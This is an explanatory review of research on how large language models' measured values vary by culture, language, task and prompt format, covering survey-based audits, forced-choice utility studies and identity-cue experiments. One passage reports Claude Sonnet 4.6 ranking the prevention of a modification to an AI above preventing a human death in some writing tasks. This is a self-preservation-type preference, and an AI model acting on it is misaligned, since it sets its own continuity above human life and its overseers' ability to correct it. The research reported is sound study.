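# Cultural, Political and Linguistic Variation in the Preferences of Large Language Models, and How to Align to It

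## What are a language model's preferences, and how can they vary?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use these models through assistants like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to answer questions, draft letters and get advice. Many of these tasks have no single right answer. Career advice to a student must weigh money, enjoyment of the work and the family's wishes, and a wedding toast can take different tones. Researchers call the regularities in how a model makes such choices its preferences, without implying that it has feelings or an inner life.

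These regularities depend on circumstances, so the same model may give different advice when the question is in another language, when the task changes, or when the prompt contains an identity cue, meaning a statement about the asker such as their country or political party. A model's default answer is the one it gives when nothing in the prompt reveals who is asking. Defaults matter because so many people receive them. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users of the company's products, and people in a group that large disagree about what a student owes to parents and what makes a good toast.

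### From predicting text to answering people

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers take a large collection of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the model's internal numbers until it gets good at guessing the next token (a word or a fragment of one). The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given but doesn't really answer questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, gave only the name and the dates in office.

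The difference came from post-training, which is all the training after pretraining that shapes how a model behaves as an assistant. Lambert describes several kinds. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on questions paired with good answers so that it learns to reply. In mathematics and programming, where software can check answers, they reward the model for correct ones. For tasks that software cannot check, they use human preferences.

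Preference data record which of two or more answers a person liked better. Developers collect comparisons because people find it much easier to tell a better answer from a worse one than to write a good one themselves. Some comparisons have no correct answer to look up, such as Lambert's example of choosing between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. The "chosen" answer was only judged better than the one beside it, and both may contain mistakes. Training can also discard information about how strong a preference was. In early work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, labellers rated this on an eight-point scale, but the training used only which answer they preferred.

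Nobody can put every answer a model writes during training in front of a person. So developers train a stand-in, the reward model, on the preference data. It usually starts life as a language model itself. The developers attach a small extra layer so that it reads a prompt with an answer and outputs one number, the reward r. An old statistical formula, the Bradley-Terry model, links those numbers to people's choices:

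P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The chance that a judge picks answer A over answer B depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. The sigmoid function turns that gap into a probability between 0 and 1, so with a gap of 1, the judge picks A about 73% of the time. Scores of 5 and 4 therefore predict the same choices as scores of 105 and 104, and a score has no meaning without another to compare it to.

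To fit the reward model, developers penalise it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer people actually chose. Suppose it scores A one point above B. If the labeller did choose A, the penalty is about 0.31; if the labeller chose B, it is about 1.31. Repeated over many thousands of pairs, the penalties push the scores towards agreement with the labellers. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers commonly add a brake that keeps the model close to where it started, since the reward is only a proxy and a model can chase it too far. (Some methods skip the separate reward model and train on the pairs directly.)

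The formula is convenient but easy to overinterpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats it as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process and does not claim that human values are really a single number. The 73% is also ambiguous. It could describe one person who chooses A 73% of the time, or a crowd in which 73 people in a hundred firmly want A and the other 27 firmly want B. The formula gives both cases the same gap of 1, which is the first problem with averaging over people who disagree.

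Developers can also start from written principles. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles called a constitution. A model drafts an answer, criticises it using one of the principles and revises it. The developers then train on the revised answers. They also ask a model which of two answers better fits a principle, which produces preference data without a human labeller.

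A general language model that labels preference comparisons in place of people is called a model judge. Developers and researchers also use judges to grade finished models. Lambert estimates that a comparison costs a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from a model. As a rule of thumb, he describes human preference data as noisy but not very biased, and model-made data as consistent but biased, so any slant a judge has will appear systematically in everything it labels. For example, researchers have documented that judges tend to rate their own answers above those of other models.

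### Whose preferences?

The phrase "the model's preferences" can refer to what a model's answers express, to what its users want, or to what the reward models and judges behind it score highly. People often treat these as the same, but they can differ.

Expressed values are the value judgements that a model's answers state or imply. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic took 700,000 real conversations with Claude from one week of February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer called for interpretation more than fact. They had a model name the values expressed in each conversation, defining a value as any normative consideration that appeared to influence the response. For example, if a user complains that a job does not match its description, an answer that suggests reshaping the role expresses "personal agency", while one that suggests using the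 time to learn something expresses "professional growth".

The study found 3,307 distinct values. A few practical ones were the most common, with "helpfulness" appearing in 23.4% of the conversations and "professionalism" in 22.9%. Many of the others depended on the task. "Healthy boundaries" came up unusually often in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in questions about controversial events. The values also depended on what the user had said. Claude often responded to "authenticity" with "authenticity", but to "deception" with "honesty". A list of one model's values therefore partly reflects what people asked it. The labels should also be treated with some caution, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned them and had also written the responses in about nine tenths of the conversations, although human reviewers who checked a sample agreed with the labels 98.8% of the time.

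Users' preferences are a separate matter and harder to observe. Huang and colleagues recorded a human value only where the user stated it explicitly, and they found none in 54.9% of the conversations. Comparisons between answers reveal more, but the labellers who make them may have little in common with the eventual users. These comparisons also measure the labellers' own preferences imperfectly. Lambert points out that the way an interface displays the options influences what people pick, and that preferences change over time, even within a long labelling session.

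Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that a reward model's scores reflect the pretrained model it started from as well as those comparisons. They examined ten leading reward models, each of which had started from either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The same developer had trained two of the reward models on the same preference data, but the one that started from Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the one that started from Llama gave them to variants of "Freedom".

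The pattern held over 54 versions of the question. Reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma group ranked words about relationships higher. The difference was medium-sized by the usual statistical standards. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training but persisted. Shrinking it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and with a third starting model, Alibaba's Qwen, even 100,000 did not close it.

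One-word replies are a small part of what a reward model scores, and a preference for the word "freedom" doesn't amount to a position on any issue. The experiment's design is still convincing. Both reward models learned from the same people's choices, so the difference between them must have come from pretraining. The same caution applies to high marks from a model judge, which show that the answers suit the judge but leave it to the users to say whether the answers suit them.

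### Value judgements and matters of style

Suppose a young man writes that his parents expect him to take over the family shop, and that he has secretly accepted a place to study music in another city. One answer is that the life is his, and he should go and break the news kindly. Another is that he owes his parents a great deal, and should put off the move until they have found someone for the shop. Readers who disagree about these answers are making different value judgements about what the son ought to do.

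A stylistic preference is a liking for one way of writing over another when the content is equally correct. It covers tone, warmth, length, layout and imagery. For example, two condolence letters to a colleague whose mother has died might both get the name right, express sorrow and offer to cover the colleague's work for a fortnight. One does this in four plain sentences, while the other also describes a summer afternoon in the mother's garden and compares grief to a tide. A reader may much prefer one letter without thinking that the other says anything false or wrong.

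A model's style can vary while its judgement stays the same. Lambert reproduces an experiment in which researchers used further training to give Llama 3.1 8B a series of personalities, then asked each version where to buy steroids. Every version declined. The sarcastic one joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger, the caring one suggested healthier approaches, and the poetic one mentioned rivers carving stone.

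Style and values are harder to separate in other cases. Lambert gives two sample replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it. The other gives much the same advice but first calls the panic a normal reaction. Most people would call that a difference of tone, but someone who thinks a frightened person is owed some comfort could fairly object that the blunt reply treats the user wrongly, which is a judgement about values as well as taste. The distinction is still worth keeping, because evidence that people like how a model writes doesn't show whether they share the values in its advice.

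### Country, language and culture

Studies of cultural variation need a way to group people, and the easiest are by the country they live in and by the language of the prompt. Both are imperfect proxies for culture, which is roughly the values, customs and expectations that a group of people share. Spanish is the main language of some twenty countries, including Mexico, Argentina and Spain, so a question in Spanish does not show where the asker lives. Conversely, a single country can have several languages, as Switzerland does with its four national languages. A Punjabi family in Birmingham may share a country with its neighbours, a language with people in Lahore, and some of its expectations about marriage with each group.

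In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a review of 70 works on how models handle human disagreement, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn against treating country, language, values and practices as interchangeable stand-ins for culture. They note that countries contain mixed populations, while religious and linguistic communities cross borders. A researcher can use a label like "Brazilian" to decide whose answers to collect, but can't infer the answers from it.

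People within one country also differ by age, faith, class, region and party, and Wu and Bodhwani add that even individuals with similar backgrounds disagree. A national average can hide these differences. They give a made-up example of a country with two equally large groups, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second still matches the national figure of 50%. Comparing smaller groups exposes this kind of error, but each further division by age, sex or religion leaves fewer survey respondents in each group, which makes the estimates for the smallest groups less reliable.

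## How are a model's values measured, and how far can the measurements be trusted?

The obvious way to find out what values a model expresses is to give it an opinion poll. Pollsters have already written the questions, and the model's answers can be compared with those of thousands of people. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a method that many later studies have adapted. Its dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans, along with the answers of 60 groups defined by traits such as age, religion and political party.

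### Giving a model an opinion poll

The researchers show the model a question with lettered options and record the probability it assigns to each letter as the next token. They leave out the option to refuse and rescale the other probabilities to sum to 1. This gives the model's answer distribution, for example 50% for "a lot", 40% for "some" and 10% for "none". They build the same kind of distribution from the answers of people in each group and calculate the distance between the two. They then average the distances over all the questions to get one number for each model and group.

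Santurkar and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for the order of the options. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share of answers moved times the number of steps they move. Dividing by N − 1, the most work possible with N options, puts the result between 0 and 1.

Suppose a question has three ordered options and the model's answers are split (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) among them. People in country A split (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and people in country B split (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). To match country A, we move 0.1 of the model's answers one step, from the second option to the first, so the distance is 0.1. To match country B, we move 0.3 two steps, from the first option to the third, and 0.1 one step, from the second to the third, so the distance is 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.7. The maximum distance with three options is 2, so the normalised distances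 are 0.05 and 0.35, and the model is much closer to country A on this question.

Many other measures ignore the order of the answer options. If everyone in a country answers "a great deal", such a measure gives the same score to a model that always answers "a fair amount" and one that always answers "not at all".

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method beyond the United States in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's international polls and 353 from the World Values Survey, a long-running survey of values in many countries. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the options, though they note that the method works with other measures. They warn that social scientists designed these surveys for people, so it is uncertain what the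 answers measure in a model.

A model can be far from a population even when both favor the same answer, because the model may put too much of its probability on that answer. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. In the worked example, a model that always gave country A's most popular answer would be 0.25 away from country A, five times as far as the model that spread its answers. Durmus and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked an Anthropic model whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose that answer. The model was closer to the Americans but far more one-sided than they were.

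A small distance between a model's answers and a country's survey scores can also mislead. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had ten models answer a 24-question values survey as an average person from each of 20 countries. The answers clustered around the middle of the scales whichever country the prompt named. India matched best only because its real scores are close to the global average.

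To correct for this, Sukiennik and colleagues divided each country's distance from the global average by the models' error for that country. A ratio of 1 means the models did about as well as giving the global average every time. India scored 1.02 and the United States 1.99, so the models captured something specific about the United States but almost nothing specific about India.

### Making the model choose

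Surveys cover only the questions pollsters thought to ask, and models may use rating scales inconsistently. An alternative is forced pairwise choice, in which the model must pick one of two options. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and, in most experiments, repeated each prompt ten times.

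From these choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, which is a number for how strongly the model favours it. They used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats each utility as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ², since the same model may choose differently on different occasions. The probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

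Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose x has a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 0.36, while y has a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.64. The means differ by 0.8 and the square root of the summed variances is 1, so the model should pick x with probability Φ(0.8), or about 79% of the time. If both variances were four times as large, the probability would fall to about 66%. The Bradley-Terry formula for reward models differs mainly in having no separate term for how variable the judgement of each option is.

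If a model chose at random, no set of utilities would predict its choices well. Mazeika and colleagues found that the predictions improved as models got larger. Circular preferences, where a model picks x over y, y over z and then z over x, fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. They also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. They concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

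They calculated exchange rates between lives in different countries. For each country, they estimated utilities for saving different numbers of lives, N, and fitted the curve U(N) = a ln(N) + b. They then used the curves to work out how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life.

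Because of the logarithm, a modest error in the estimated utilities can halve or double the reported number of lives. If a is 1 for both countries, a gap of 2.3 between their values of b gives an exchange rate of ten to one, and a gap of 1.6 gives five to one.

In *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) used forced choice on a much larger scale. They sent 20.3 million queries to GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, with questions such as "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" and an instruction to pick one. The queries covered 311 kinds of comparison, some between countries and others between states, cities or neighbourhoods. Each pair of countries, from a set of 197, was presented in both orders. A country gained a point if the model chose it both times and lost a point if the model chose it neither time.

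The rankings often favoured richer places. ChatGPT put every high-income country in the top category for where people are "smarter", and nearly all African countries in the middle or below. Kerche and colleagues call this bias an intrinsic feature of generative AI. In the University of Oxford's summary of the result, *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026), ChatGPT systematically favours wealthier, Western regions.

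The maps do show such a pattern, but Kerche and colleagues describe their reading of them as interpretive and did not test the rankings statistically against income. There were also exceptions, with Iran first for poetry and Nigeria near the top for music. Repeating a query gave the same answer 97% of the time, but they had set the model's randomness close to zero, so this is weak evidence of how consistent the answers would be in ordinary use. The instruction to pick one also produces a different kind of answer from what a user would normally see. When they asked ChatGPT for the best country in the world without that instruction, it gave a long reply listing different countries for different criteria, though all the countries were rich and most were Western.

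### What happens when the format changes

If these methods measure something about the model, trivial changes to the question shouldn't change its answers much. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested this on five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It reversed the order of the answer scale in 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. It compared the effects with the variation between 15 countries, whose average answers had a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The changes in format often moved the models' answers by more than that.

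In another, less direct test, GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting cultural tones, for example one individualist and one collectivist, and the models then rated 600 such pairs. Asking for reasons before the rating made the most difference, shifting the average rating by 0.77 for letters that differed in long-term or short-term outlook and by 0.49 for letters that differed in indulgence or restraint.

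Telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach also changed the ratings on three of the six cultural dimensions. Khan and colleagues regard these roles as interchangeable here, which is debatable because an applicant and an employer may want different things from a letter. Other changes had little effect, and the effect of using four, five or six points on the rating scale was always below 0.09.

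Measured preferences can depend heavily on whether the model is allowed to answer that it has none. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the value of lives in 11 of the countries that Mazeika and colleagues had used. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, it favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose that option for every pair.

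Mazeika and colleagues partly addressed the concern that the forced format created the ranking. They noticed that models often signal indifference by giving the same letter in both orders. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever came first, but it chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split, so pure indifference of this kind would have given every country the same value. GPT-4o did lean towards some countries when it had to choose, and this could matter in software that forces a choice. But when it was allowed to decline, GPT-4o did not make the trade described as "ten American lives for one Japanese life".

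Other models also often decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness or privacy, they ranked higher. When the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", they gave one of those answers in 48% to 100% of the comparisons.

The measured gap between a model's stated values and its choices depends partly on which answers the experimenter allows. Mahajan and colleagues compared each model's ranking of 16 values with its choices in written dilemmas, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when every answer had to be decisive. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could decline to rank two values in the abstract but still had to choose in the dilemmas. When models could decline in both, the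 correlation dropped to around zero or below for many of them, because few decisive answers remained.

Khan and colleagues also tested two assumptions about what we can infer from a result. One is extrapolability, which means that a model that matches a culture on some issues will match it on others. To test this, they had the five models answer a survey as people from 65 countries, 13 per model. The survey measures psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, such as individualism and attitudes to hierarchy. They clustered the countries using all six dimensions, then using fewer.

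Clusters based on only one or two dimensions matched those based on all six little better than chance. With most of the six, agreement rose above 0.8 (1 is a perfect match), although some rise is inevitable as the partial set approaches the full one. Real survey data from the same countries showed much the same pattern, so the problem isn't specific to language models. A handful of questions can't establish a country's cultural position either.

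The other assumption, steerability, is that a prompt can make a model answer as people from a named culture would. Khan and colleagues compared the models' answers with those of people in 15 countries on the same 180 questions. With a prompt from earlier research, the average distance between a model and a country was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. With a prompt that software optimised using half of the human answers, the ratio was still 1.94.

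Another country's answers would therefore have been a better guide to Nigerian opinion than the answers of one of these models. Part of the gap probably comes from comparing a model's single answers with national averages, which lie closer to the middle of the scale and so to each other. The large drop from 6.14 to 1.94 also means that one failed prompt doesn't show what a model can do.

### Changing the task around the question

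People usually ask a model to write something, rather than to choose between "A" and "B", and it makes judgements along the way. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) placed pairwise choices inside writing tasks. The model chose while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script; in other cases it saw only the question. It could reason briefly before choosing. The study collected more than 1.2 million decisions from five models, ranging from a small Llama model to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

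The first experiment revisited which countries models favour by having five models compare 15 countries on six traits. Four traits were matters of opinion, such as which country has "better vibes", and two had a factual basis, such as life expectancy. Trhlik and colleagues then compared each model's choices on each trait between ten pairs of tasks, which made 300 comparisons. Of these, 37% showed a statistically significant shift. The share was 40% for the opinion traits and 31% for the factual ones.

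The task affected the results much more than the wording of the questions or the randomness setting did. Rewording the questions for one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B, shifted 10% of the comparisons. Changing the randomness setting shifted 5%, which is about what chance alone would produce at the usual threshold for significance.

The bare question was a poor baseline. Compared with each model's own average over the five conditions, it moved the rankings towards the Global North (roughly, the world's richer countries) in all five models. The video script moved them towards the Global South. An audit that uses only the bare question, as Kerche and colleagues' did, therefore samples a model near one end of its range.

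The direction of the bias also varied between models. On matters of opinion, Claude, Alibaba's Qwen and a model from the French company Mistral all leaned towards the Global South overall, so it is hard to regard the pattern in GPT-4o-mini as intrinsic to generative AI.

The second experiment repeated Mazeika and colleagues' method with 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented in different regions, sums of money, animals saved and events such as nuclear war. The overall ranking of outcomes was very similar from task to task, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of tasks.

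Exchange rates moved even more. Trhlik and colleagues calculated the rate between two outcomes under each of the five conditions and divided the largest by the smallest. The median result across pairs of outcomes was 2.47, though the typical difference between two conditions was smaller, at 1.55 times. A rate can more than double between a news article and a Reddit post, so it is not a fixed property of the model. The size of the change may not carry over exactly to the earlier figures, because Trhlik and colleagues used simple ratios of utilities, while Mazeika and colleagues used fitted curves.

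In six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a modification to an AI above preventing one human death when it was writing a school essay. It did so in two regions when writing the video script, and in none under the other three conditions.

The experiment can't show why the task affects the results. The model's judgement may change, or the model may be estimating what readers of a school essay or a Reddit post expect. People also adapt to their audience, and users may want some of this adaptation. Results can also change with who seems to be asking, which matters particularly in audits of political bias. There is little reason to expect better models to be steadier, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five and the smallest Llama model was the least.

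### Do the broad orderings settle the matter?

Someone who believes that models have stable values could accept all of this and argue from the correlation of 0.96 that the broad ordering is real and only exact positions change. The average shift between two tasks was about two and a half places in a list of 50.

Experiments in which choices have consequences provide further support. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested 20 models from ten providers, and each model had to carry out the tasks it chose. All 20 had similar preferences over questions and over tasks from different occupations, so they were not choosing at random.

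The reply is a good answer to that claim, but it doesn't support the more specific ones. People almost everywhere prefer saving a life to receiving money, and receiving money to being in debt. A model with the same broad ordering could still have the values of nearly any culture. Cultural and political differences are mostly about finer questions, such as how much weight to give to parents, strangers, animals or the nation. In Trhlik and colleagues' data, the rankings within human life and animal welfare were among the least stable, while those for world events such as nuclear war hardly changed. The measurements are less reliable on the questions people disagree about, which are the ones studies of variation need to measure.

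Coherent choices may also have little influence on what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports utilities that predicted more than 85% of a model's unseen choices in all 28 combinations of model and subject tested. The researchers then gave the models writing tasks framed as a competition, in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes highly and others low, but its preferences did not act as incentives in the tasks. A utility can therefore predict a model's choices very well and still be a poor guide to the quality of its work.

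### What a sound measurement needs

Researchers should vary the wording of each question. They can also reverse the options, include a neutral answer in some versions, and publish the range of results along with the average. Khan and colleagues also recommend registering the design in advance, because with so many defensible formats it is easy to pick one that gives a striking result. They suggest having others try to disprove the finding.

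The tasks should resemble real use. Trhlik and colleagues advise researchers to report the setting with each result, and either test several settings or limit the conclusion to the one they tested. Huang and colleagues at Anthropic labelled the values in real conversations. This method comes closest to what users see, but researchers cannot control what people ask.

Each question also needs repeated samples. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared four small models' average answers to World Values Survey questions with those of people in several countries, measuring the gap as a mean squared difference on a scale from 0 to 1. A Mistral model that reasoned before answering was 0.022 from the United States when he sampled many replies, but 0.188 when he took only its single most likely reply. For comparison, the United States and Britain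 are 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran are 0.069 apart. Changing this one setting therefore changed the model's measured gap from the United States by more than twice the gap between Germany and Iran. Libovický recommends dozens of samples for each question.

Finally, researchers should say which people they compared the model with and which measure of distance they used. "Aligned with human values" means little unless we know whether the humans were Pew's American respondents, adults in 15 countries or the paid labellers of one company.

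A model can match a population's average answers and still combine opinions in an unusual way. In surveys, people who want religion to play a larger role in society are also more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home, and Libovický checked whether the models' answers were linked in similar ways. The Mistral setup with the best average match to Americans was about as close to them as another Western country would be, but it had one of the poorer matches on these links. The links between its answers were unlike those in any population in the comparison. They were 1.62 away from the American links on his measure, while no two countries were more than 0.95 apart.

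## Whose culture do a model's default answers resemble?

Early studies found that OpenAI's GPT models answered values surveys much as people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries do. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT's answers to World Values Survey questions, 1,000 per question, with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were most similar to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. Answers from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the least similar.

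Atari and colleagues found that the more a nation's culture differed from that of the United States, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's. Across the 49 nations with a published measure of that difference, the correlation was −0.70. They call GPT's psychology WEIRD, an acronym for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.

The resemblance extended beyond opinions to how GPT grouped things. In one task, GPT had to pick the two most closely related of three things, such as shampoo, hair and beard. Hair and beard belong to the same category, while shampoo is used on hair. People in WEIRD societies are more likely to pair things by category, and GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

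GPT was closest to these countries, but not especially close. It was an outlier on two of the statistical dimensions that summarised the survey answers.

### What newer models show

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several from China. It used ten survey questions to place each model on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, a standard chart of national values. One axis runs from traditional, religious values to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance and personal autonomy.

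Two models refused some of the questions, so the researchers couldn't place them. The other ten, including the Chinese ones, all fell in the self-expression half, but their positions on the secular axis ranged from −1.72 for GPT-4o-mini to 3.96 for a small Qwen model. These exact positions mean little, because changing the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units, which is comparable to the distance between countries. Most of the 12 were also small models that were no longer new in 2026.

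The evidence is less clear on whether Chinese models differ from American ones. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that American values persist in Chinese models. But it describes a 2024 comparison in which two Chinese models, ChatGLM-2 and Ernie, expressed collectivist values, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini expressed individualist ones.

The Economist has since mapped more recent models. According to the investor Tomasz Tunguz, most of them sit in the self-expression half of the map, and GPT-4o is very close to DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. Yet R1 and a later DeepSeek model lie at opposite ends of the secular axis. A model's country of origin, or even its developer, is therefore a poor guide to its position.

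"Western" also includes countries whose values differ. The company Transformer Lab compared five families of models with survey results on ten questions where Canadians and Americans differ most. According to The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, the study suggests that the models may be spreading Canadian values.

### Claude's answers and 90 countries

*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026), a more detailed study of one developer's models, also found that the United States was not the closest match. It used 55 World Values Survey questions on religion, gender, tolerance, political authority, economics and what is morally justifiable. Pourdavood gave priority to questions on which national averages differ most, so the results describe Claude only on divisive subjects.

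Claude Sonnet 4 answered each question five times in survey form, and also answered a version written as a request for advice. For example, the survey asks how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 to 10. In the advice version, a parent writes that their 19-year-old son has just come out, and that they feel torn because the grandparents want them to tell him it is wrong. Pourdavood repeated the survey part with Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has since released newer models, which may answer differently.

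Claude's survey answers correlated most strongly with the national averages of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States came 14th at 0.77. Pakistan (0.29) and Libya (0.28) came last. Haiku's answers had a correlation of 0.96 with Sonnet's.

The broad order of countries is believable because a comparison of full answer distributions produced nearly the same ranking. The exact ranks are less certain because only 52 questions produced usable answers, and the 95% confidence intervals for Germany (0.77 to 0.92) and the United States (0.63 to 0.86) overlap.

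The correlations may also all be too high. The questions' scales range in length from two points to eleven, and Pourdavood does not describe converting them to a common scale for this calculation. Without that step, questions with longer scales would tend to get higher numbers from Claude and from every country, which would raise even Libya's correlation.

### Are the answers beyond any human population?

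Pourdavood also found that Claude's answers lay outside the range of all 90 national averages on 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, and calls this "beyond-human extremity". Asked how justifiable homosexuality is, for instance, Claude answered 10, while the national averages ran from 1.12 to 9.02. On the death penalty it answered 1, and the lowest national average was 1.67.

The numbers are correct, but the label is misleading because national averages lie towards the middle of the scale, so one person's answer can easily fall outside all of them. The clearest case is a question about having drug addicts as neighbours. The two possible answers are scored 1 and 2, and the national averages run from 1.01 to 1.64. Claude's answer of 2 is above all of them, but any individual answer to this question falls outside the range of national averages. In the country that averaged 1.64,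 64% of people gave the same answer as Claude.

Longer scales have the same problem. When asked whether men make better leaders, Claude chose 4, the strongest disagreement, while the highest national average was 3.69. At least 69% of people in that country must also have chosen 4. On the self-expression axis as a whole, Claude scored 1.88, barely above Denmark's 1.87.

A fairer test would compare Claude with individual people and count how many give a similar set of answers. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) comes closer to this by sorting World Values Survey respondents into five types according to their values. Current models are most similar to a type called the "Dynamic Challenger", which accounts for only 10.5% of respondents but is still within the range of human values.

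Like text-davinci-003, Claude gave much more uniform answers than people within a country do. It gave the same answer all five times on 40 of the 47 questions, even though Pourdavood set its randomness to the maximum. This consistency may depend on how the instructions are worded. When Nguyen and Ahmad varied the wording for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, its answers about homosexuality had a standard deviation of 1.23 on the ten-point scale.

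### Does mentioning a country change the advice?

People sometimes mention where they are from when they ask for advice. This identity cue is weaker than cultural prompting, which tells the model to answer as a person from that country would. Two 2026 studies tested such cues and got seemingly opposite results.

Pourdavood added the sentence "I'm writing to you from [country]" to the requests for advice, naming one of 12 countries. A model judge then estimated where each reply fell on the original survey scale. The study reports the changes as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

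The average size of the effect was 0.11, and it was not statistically significant for any country. In three quarters of the comparisons, the estimated position did not change. When it did, it moved towards the named country's values 60% of the time. Claude left the matter to the user's own culture or values in only 3.5% of replies.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) found much larger effects. The audit used ten dilemmas, such as a newly married woman whose husband expects her to give up her career, and an eldest child with a job offer abroad and ageing parents at home. Two model judges scored the replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). When the user named a country, the advice became more collectivist (effect size d = −1.21 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.61 for GPT-5.4 and −0.55 for Claude Sonnet 4.5).

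| | Pourdavood | Jeripity Venkata |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Cue | "I'm writing to you from…", at the start | "I am from…", just before the final question |
| Requests | 55, one for each survey question | 10 personal dilemmas |
| Outcome | Position on the survey question | Overall individualism, from 1 to 5 |
| Judge's information | Reply and survey question, without the user's message | Reply and the user's country |

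The two results may not conflict for Claude. The audit's baseline was only ten answers per model, and the 95% interval for Claude's effect, −1.35 to 0.13, includes zero. The effect is clearest for Gemini, which Pourdavood did not test.

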